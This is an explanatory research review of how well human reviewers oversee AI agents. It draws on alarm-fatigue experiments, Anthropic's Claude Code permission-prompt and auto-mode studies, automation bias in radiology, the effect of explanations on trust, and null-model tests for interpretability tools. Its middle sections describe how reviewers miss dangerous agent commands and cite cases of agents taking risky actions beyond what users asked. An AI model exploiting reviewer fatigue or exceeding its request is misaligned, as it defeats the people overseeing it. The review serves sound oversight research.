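People may stop responding to alerts because of habituation, in which a repeated signal loses its effect even if it is still informative. They may be overloaded, with too much to do to judge each alert properly. Or they may have learned that most alerts do not matter and rationally chosen to spend their time elsewhere. The response rate falls in every case, but the remedies differ. Changing an alert's appearance might counter habituation, and a lighter workload might relieve overload, but neither would give people a reason to respond to alerts they have correctly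 judged to be poor.

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of alarm reliability on how people respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms begin to ignore true ones. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. The rest responded to all the alarms or none.

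By matching their response rate to the alarms' reliability, these students were less accurate than they could have been. If 75% of alarms are true and a student cannot tell which, responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic while an alarm system flagged products as faulty. The system always flagged 80% of faulty products and 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only the base rate of faults, so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. By the second half, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when at least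 70% were true.

Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This made sense under the scoring rules, which gave two points for a correct decision and took away two for a wrong one. In general, if responding to a false alarm costs *C* and ignoring a true one costs *M*, a person who cannot check should respond when the probability that the alarm is true exceeds

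*C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, responding to an alarm is worthwhile when it has more than a 50% chance of being true. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 1%, and ignoring alarms that are true 10% of the time would be a serious mistake.

Manzey and colleagues then let 80 other students check each alarm before responding, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But when half the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 61 arithmetic tasks on average, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds made little difference to how often students ignored alarms, but adding another task did.

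These findings are encouraging for AI oversight, because a reviewer can usually check an alert by reading the transcript. But the students' checks took seconds and always gave the right answer, while reading a transcript takes much longer and may leave the reviewer unsure. The sessions were also short, with blocks of about 13 minutes, so they provide little evidence about what happens after weeks of false alarms.

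The reliability of alerts does not always affect how people respond to them. In a driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether they were reliable or not. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers' compliance was similar despite different false-alarm rates, and others in which more false alarms reduced compliance.

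The causes are harder to separate in everyday clinical work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 clinicians responded to almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and screening tests. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in their average per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no significant difference. Their response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although habituation would predict a decline.

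These results suggest that the total amount of work was not the problem, but they are consistent with both overload within a visit and rational discounting. A doctor who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder in March may have the same reason in June. Patients who trigger many reminders may also have more urgent problems to discuss. Habituation does seem to occur elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

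A quick dismissal need not be a sign of fatigue. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many felt they could recognize an alert from its title or colour and dismiss it without fatigue. Some found alerts tiring because interpreting them took so much effort. Others said an alert they dismissed at once had still been a useful reminder. Newton and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should ask clinicians about their experiences as well as counting overrides.

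### Permission prompts for AI agents

Some AI systems ask for human attention whether or not anything is wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. These prompts depend mainly on the type of action, so a routine command and a disastrous one can produce the same prompt. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, about one prompt in a thousand matters.

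Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", which blocks actions it judges to be risky and allows the rest without asking.

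The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far they overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers added little to the classifier because they rarely caught commands it missed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

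Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like alert fatigue, but testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue that built up during the session cannot explain most of the failures. Testers may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other work, not understood the commands, or assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage.

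The later decline may have come from fatigue, or testers may have reasonably inferred from 50 harmless prompts that the next one would be harmless too. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to put the dangerous command at a random point in the session and vary how many of the earlier prompts were dangerous. If the decline came from that inference, it should be smaller when more of the earlier prompts were dangerous.

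Anthropic tested its own product and published the results to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss easily because of these limitations, but developers protecting their own projects might do considerably better than the testers.

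The 89% is also only the classifier's sensitivity, and Anthropic does not give its false-alarm rate in this experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives that rate for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' work but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something risky that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic wrote then that for people who carefully approve every action, switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

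In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure is weak evidence of how carefully they read them, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of plans when Claude asks whether to go ahead with them. This shows that they don't approve everything by reflex, but people can reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, so it isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

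Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes studies in which some hospital staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms they found exhausting. When people bypass alerts, a reviewer's catch rate overstates the protection the alerts provide, because some dangerous actions never reach a reviewer.

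Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because users chose their own mode. Those who chose manual approval might have been doing riskier work, for example.

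### When more review catches less

If people become less attentive with every alert, sending them more alerts could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation. A guard, which is partly based on a language model, scores each action that a coding agent proposes from 0 to 100 for risk. It allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest to a simulated human reviewer. After ℓ escalations, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

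*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches everything for the first 50 escalations. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each further escalation, until it reaches 20% at the ninetieth and stays there.

With this capacity, the system was safest when the guard escalated 72% of actions. At that rate, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything. For capacities of 10 and 25, the best escalation rate was 64%. The guard wrongly allowed too many dangerous actions below the best rate, and the reviewer was too tired to catch enough of them above it.

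The same formula changes the result for the 10,000 transcripts. If a reviewer with a capacity of 50 reads all 209 alerts, and the 9 harmful transcripts are spread evenly among them, the reviewer will catch about 4. Now suppose a second tool has a sensitivity of only 60% but a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. It flags 6 harmful transcripts and about 40 harmless ones. That is within the reviewer's capacity, so the reviewer catches all 6, more than with the first tool. A reviewer who stayed fully attentive, however, would catch 9 with the first tool and 6 with the second.

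The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The study had no human reviewers, and nobody has fitted the curve to data from real ones. The curve also starts at perfect performance, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. It treats true and false alerts as equally tiring, although the alarm experiments found that reliability often matters.

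The simulation's actions were also unusually risky. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, choosing mainly difficult cases, and judged that 83 of them required approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, false alarms would take up far more of a reviewer's attention, and the best escalation rate could be much lower than 64%.

The order of the alerts matters too. A reviewer who is approving an agent's actions as they happen can't postpone the harmless ones, so these use up attention before a dangerous one arrives. Someone reading finished transcripts can start with the highest scores. Under Turan's formula, adding transcripts to the end of that list would not reduce the attention given to those at the top, though the later ones might not be worth the time.

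### How developers supervise agents

Developers who use agents every week already ration their attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent and reviewing the finished code.

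This fits the rejection rates in Claude Code, where users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts. Reviewing a plan is a sensible use of time because a developer can change the direction of the work before the agent has written anything. However, the developers also tended to assume that the agent had followed the plan, so they used it to judge work they had not fully checked. An agent can agree to a sound plan and still run a dangerous command while carrying it out.

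They took other shortcuts when reviewing the finished work. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything that looked odd. When an agent used a programming library they didn't know, some simply trusted it. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary ways to cope with more material than anyone can read, not as laziness. Each correction can also create more work, because the agent may change other parts of the code while fixing a fault, and the developer then has to review everything again.

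Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of code intended for a larger system, because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked. Others let agents work almost unsupervised on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Like the hospital staff who answered severe alarms first, these developers paid more attention where a mistake would matter most.

The interviews have clear limits. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. This may be why they saw little need to watch the agents in real time. Agents now often work for much longer without supervision, which leaves more to review afterwards and more time for an early mistake to spread.

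Long experience with agents may also make people worse at overseeing them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand over more of their work get less practice at the skills they need to judge it. Some of the evidence they cite comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it does not show how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents. But if they are right, reducing false alarms would not be enough, because a rested, attentive reviewer could look at a true alert and still not know enough to recognize the danger.

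## Does a highlight on a harmless case change the reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer who knows too little to recognize a danger may also be unable to dismiss a false highlight. Automation bias can lead reviewers to act on a false highlight or to overlook a fault because the tool did not mark it. Some of the best evidence on both errors comes from radiology, where researchers can show doctors the same scan with and without a mark and compare their answers with the correct diagnosis.

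In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (dangerous bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. They each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial AI software and once without. In ten scans, the software had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel. The radiologists rated each vessel from "certainly not present" to "certainly present" and said whether the patient needed another scan. The table shows their responses to the falsely marked vessels, with 30 ratings for each group and condition.

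| Experience | Rated "certainly not present" without AI | Rated "certainly not present" with AI | MRI scans recommended without AI | MRI scans recommended with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced group changed by more than chance could easily explain. When the marks made readers more suspicious of a vessel, it was usually one they had confidently dismissed when reading without AI, so the marks raised new doubts as well as settling existing ones. A move from "certainly" to "likely" absent would not change a diagnosis, but the extra MRI scans would cost money and worry patients.

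The software also raised overall sensitivity from 88% to 97%, mainly because inexperienced readers went from finding 69% of the aneurysms to finding all of them. The overall false-alarm rate stayed at 21%. For inexperienced readers it rose from 19% to 34%, but the study was so small that this could be chance. Average reading time fell by about a quarter.

Kim and colleagues told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images, and first showed them five examples in which the AI was right. Both choices may have strengthened the effect of the false marks. On the other hand, the readers faced no legal risk. A false highlight can change what reviewers do without changing what they believe. Two of the readers said that in practice they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy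 when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Experience protected radiologists less in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

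| Experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison does not include readings without suggestions, so these differences combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that experts can follow wrong advice, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work.

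The difference in tasks may explain why very experienced readers resisted the marks in one study but not the suggestions in the other. A radiologist can inspect a marked vessel and decide whether it bulges. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories are harder to tell apart, so a wrong suggestion may seem reasonable. A BI-RADS suggestion that is too high is the error closest to a false highlight. Inexperienced readers were more likely to follow these suggestions than either of the other groups, which is consistent with the other study.

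### When a reviewer should change their mind

Becoming more suspicious after seeing a highlight is not always a mistake. If a tool has sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, a reviewer should update the odds that a case is harmful as follows:

odds after a highlight = odds before × *s* / *f*

odds after no highlight = odds before × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

Kim and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 91.2% and a false-alarm rate of 16.5% for aneurysm software. At those rates, a mark multiplies the odds of an aneurysm by about 5.5, so a reader who estimated a 1% chance should raise it to about 5%. The absence of a mark divides the odds by about 9.5, which would reduce a 30% chance to about 4%. Readers make an error when they change their estimate by more than this, or when they stop examining the image themselves. They should change it by less if the tool responds to features they have already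 considered, because its mark then adds little new evidence.

If a tool marks something in every case, *s* and *f* are both 100%, so a highlight doesn't change the odds. If reviewers responded to its highlights as the inexperienced radiologists responded to false marks, they would become too suspicious of every harmless case.

### Overlooking what the tool did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied both errors in ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 harmless cases that it had marked.

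On harmless cases with false marks, the readers' false-alarm rate fell from 79% without AI to 61% with it, so the marks did not make them more likely to raise a false alarm. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The missing marks seem to have made them overlook cancers they would otherwise have found. Eye tracking gives some support to this explanation, as the readers' eyes stopped at slightly fewer points per second on the cancers the AI missed than they had without AI. However, every reader did the unaided round first, so the order could have contributed to the changes.

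False marks may have reassured readers because each came with a score from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for further tests without AI, but only two did so with it. Readers may have inferred from the low scores that the AI had rated the areas as not very suspicious, which a coloured region without a score would not have shown.

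The researchers suggest that developers should focus on reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false marks. But lowering the threshold to do this would add marks, which they also warn against because readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. A lower threshold might also be bad for novices, given how they responded to false marks on brain scans.

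Looking less at unmarked areas does no harm if the tool is right about them. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. The same habit can save time on most images but lead radiologists to miss a cancer on the few where the AI has overlooked one.

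A tool's threshold can also be wrong for the cases a reviewer is reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists, working in pairs, read them first without AI and later with it. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

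| Reading | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 2% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% |

After seeing the AI's output, the readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only six the other way. The woman was healthy in 111 of the 168 cases, so most of these changes were correct. In their final decisions with AI, the readers raised 71 fewer false alarms but also found 23 fewer cancers. This might be a good trade-off in ordinary screening, where nearly every woman is healthy, but a bad one in a group where half have cancer.

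The first two rows suggest that the mix of cases affects reviewers even without highlights. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe that the study's readers gradually noticed how many of the images showed cancer and became more inclined to suspect it. The comparison is imperfect, because the original readers were different people who could also see each woman's earlier images and medical history. But someone who reads only the highest-scoring AI transcripts could similarly become more inclined to call harmless ones harmful.

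### Software that marked most normal mammograms

US regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of highlighting software for mammograms, in 1998. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 experiment with 19 radiologists, CAD marked 73 of 89 cancer-free cases, or 82%. It also marked the right place in 16 of 31 cancers that earlier readers had missed. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these cancer cases, up from 32.2% without it. Their false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 recalled more women for further tests.

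The increase in false alarms matters more in ordinary screening, because few women have cancer. At seven American facilities that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 both before and after.

In a later and larger study, false alarms did not increase with CAD, but there was still no benefit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The false-alarm rate was 8.4% with CAD and 8.6% without, and sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. The similar false-alarm rates suggest that radiologists had learned to dismiss almost all the false marks, which was necessary because even on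 an optimistic estimate CAD produced 2,000 to 4,000 of them for each additional cancer it helped to find.

Radiologists can dismiss false marks and still miss lesions that CAD leaves unmarked. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but they cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal if CAD had left them unmarked. So even when a tool marks almost every image, reviewers can miss a fault because the marks are somewhere else.

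Despite this history, highlights can be useful. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers without it. Newer AI has done better. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%, and an interim analysis found a false-alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups.

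### Does it matter what the explanation says?

People reviewing AI transcripts will often see a written explanation beside the highlight. If they respond mainly to the fact that there is an explanation, even an empty one could make a false highlight more convincing.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites a 1978 experiment on empty reasons by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 93% agreed when they heard "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when they heard that the person was in a rush. With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they heard that the person was in a rush. An empty reason seems to work best when the request is small.

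Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test in 2019 with software that recommended meals. People reported about as much trust with empty explanations as with real ones. But the study had only 30 participants in three groups, and it measured trust rather than whether people accepted wrong advice.

Studies of language models usually compare real explanations with none, and several have found that explanations increase acceptance without improving judgement. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people could earn money by correctly judging whether an AI's answers were right. They accepted more answers as correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions but did not improve the average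 accuracy of their decisions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could spot some errors without an explanation.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a document. Adding an AI-written explanation made them trust the AI more and rely more on its answers, although they did not trust the explanation more than the document.

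An explanation can improve a reviewer's judgement when it makes errors easier to find. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. With only the AI's answer, people agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With an AI-written explanation, they did better on both, at 89.2% and 47.5%, but still left more than half the errors uncorrected. The explanation may have helped because an LSAT question contains the information needed to check the reasoning.

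*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies that also had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with AI help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

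Seeing arguments for both sides may help too, though the evidence is weaker. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw AI-written arguments for each of two possible answers were more accurate than other participants when the AI's own guess was wrong, but not overall. The first result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

The study closest to AI oversight is Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from Google DeepMind. People checked facts in AI-written text with the help of an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An oversight tool could likewise show the flagged action and what the user had asked for, and leave the reviewer to decide whether they conflict.

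But people have to use the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people most likely to accept a false highlight may also be least likely to open the evidence beside it.

### From scans to AI transcripts

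Both kinds of error probably occur among people who review AI transcripts. They are not limited to images or to advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to transcript review. A radiologist looks for a known disease, and a later biopsy can often show whether the reading was right. A transcript reviewer may have to decide whether an agent intended to deceive someone, and may never learn the answer. Few reviewers have probably had years of feedback on such cases, so the results for inexperienced radiologists may be the better guide to how reviewers respond to false highlights.

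But some transcript highlights are easier to check than a mark on a scan. If a tool reports that an agent deleted a file without permission, the reviewer can look for the command and the user's instructions. A report that the agent was hiding its motives is harder to check, and the reviewer may have to read dozens of pages and still be unsure. False highlights about motives are probably more dangerous, because a plausible explanation is easy to write and hard to disprove. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same harmless transcripts with and without each kind of highlight, as Kim and colleagues did with scans.

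### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. The rule covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices. It does not cover every AI agent, so a company reviewing transcripts from a coding assistant may have no duty under it.

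As adopted in 2024, the EU's Act applies these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. So whether a provider must already comply depends on the status of those amendments.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received its ordinary suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the training may still have reduced the effect. A radiologist who has the right to override a system may also hesitate to do so for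 fear of having to defend that decision in court.

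## How can a tool test whether there is anything to show?

Since even trained reviewers can follow false suggestions, it would be better if tools did not display them. To hold back a false highlight, a tool needs to know how strong its findings tend to be when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its name from the 2009 brain scan, sets out a general way to check this with null models:

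1. Choose a statistic that measures how strong a finding is, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Run the tool on the model under study and record the statistic.
3. Run the same tool in the same way on *B* null models and record the statistic for each.
4. Calculate the *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request, and is right 81% of the time. A researcher then trains the same kind of probe on each of 20 null models. If three of these probes reach 81% or more, *p* is 4/21, or about 0.19. If none does, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

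This is the lowest value possible with 20 null models, however large the lead. If the model were no different from the null models, its result would be equally likely to take any place among the 21, so it would come first by luck one time in 21. Adding 1 to both parts of the fraction counts the model's own result as one of the 21. Without this, *p* would be 0, wrongly suggesting that luck could not explain the result. With 100 null models, the lowest possible value is 0.0099. Whatever the value of *B*, a model no different from the null models will get a *p*-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

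Like the ranked lists described earlier, the formula uses only the rank of the result. But it ranks the result against null models, so the tool can report that it found nothing.

### Probes on trained and random networks

The paper tries this procedure on three kinds of probe, each time with 100 randomized versions of the model. In the first experiment, the probes used the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the randomized models. The gap did tend to widen in later layers. Even a randomized model gives each word its own vector, so a probe can probably learn that "terrible" tends to appear in bad reviews.

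In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location (an R² of 0.45), and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings and, by the last layer, clearly better than the random layers. Pythia's trained layers therefore make location easier to predict, but most of what a probe finds in them was already in the embeddings.

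Correcting for multiple tests was enough for the salmon but would not have helped with BERT, because probes on random networks really can classify reviews. Only the comparison with random networks shows that the probes' success is not evidence of what the model has learned.

### What beating a null model means

The paper lists several null models, which answer different questions.

| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
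|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's design and its input | Training made a difference |
| Layers random, embeddings kept | The above and the trained word vectors | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| Labels shuffled | The trained model's activations | The activations carry information about the labels |
| Activations rotated at random | The distances and angles between activations | The finding depends on particular neurons |
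| Partly trained model | Everything learned up to that point | Later training made a difference |

BERT's sentiment probes did much better than guessing, so they would almost certainly beat probes trained on shuffled labels. But the probes on random networks would also beat the shuffled-label probes. Rotating the activations doesn't help test an ordinary linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations is equally accurate. Rotation would be a better test of a claim that individual neurons represent individual concepts.

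No null model is always the strictest. Shuffling was too easy to beat in *PhysSAE*, but it was the stricter of two tests in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026). That study estimates a direction in a model's activations that represents a cue, then shifts the activations along that direction to see whether the output changes. One null model uses a random direction typical of the model's activations, which tests whether any such direction would have an effect. The other shuffles the labels and repeats the whole estimation, which tests whether the fitting procedure could produce the effect without information about the cue.

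Failing to beat a null model does not prove that something is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that BERT's other layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is already in the embeddings and remains even after passing through random layers. It is therefore accurate to report that the signal is "no stronger than in random networks", but not that it is "not present". Beating a null model also does not prove that the network uses the information, since a probe can decode a place's location from activations even if the model never uses it.

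### When several explanations fit

A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. In its example, a tiny model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. The model outputs 1 if either component contains a 1, so its output always equals its input.

A researcher who switches off component B sees that the output is still correct and concludes that component A produces it. Another researcher switches off A and concludes that B does. Both explanations fit perfectly and are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the model output 1, which an explanation that includes only B fails to predict. Only the explanation with both components predicts the results of all such experiments.

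Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits (parts of a network that perform a task) could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

If pathways A and B can each produce a harmful behaviour, an overseer who disables only A will not stop it. Comparing the finding with random networks would not reveal this, because the explanation based on A and the one based on B could both easily outperform that baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits, such as "either pathway is sufficient", until an experiment distinguishes between them. In a large network, however, researchers may not know which experiment would do so.

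### Testing many features at once

If a tool tests 1,000 features for a link to deception and reports every feature with a *p*-value of 0.05 or less, it will report about 50 even if none has such a link. The two kinds of correction that removed the false positives from the salmon scan also work here.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, giving 0.00005 for 1,000 features. This limits the chance of reporting even one false finding to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from lowest to highest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k* / *m*. It then finds the largest *p*-value that meets its cut-off, and reports that feature and all those earlier in the list. The table shows both methods for five features.

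| Feature | *p*-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Bonferroni reports it | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.01 | No | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.01 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.01 | No | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.01 | No | 0.05 | No |

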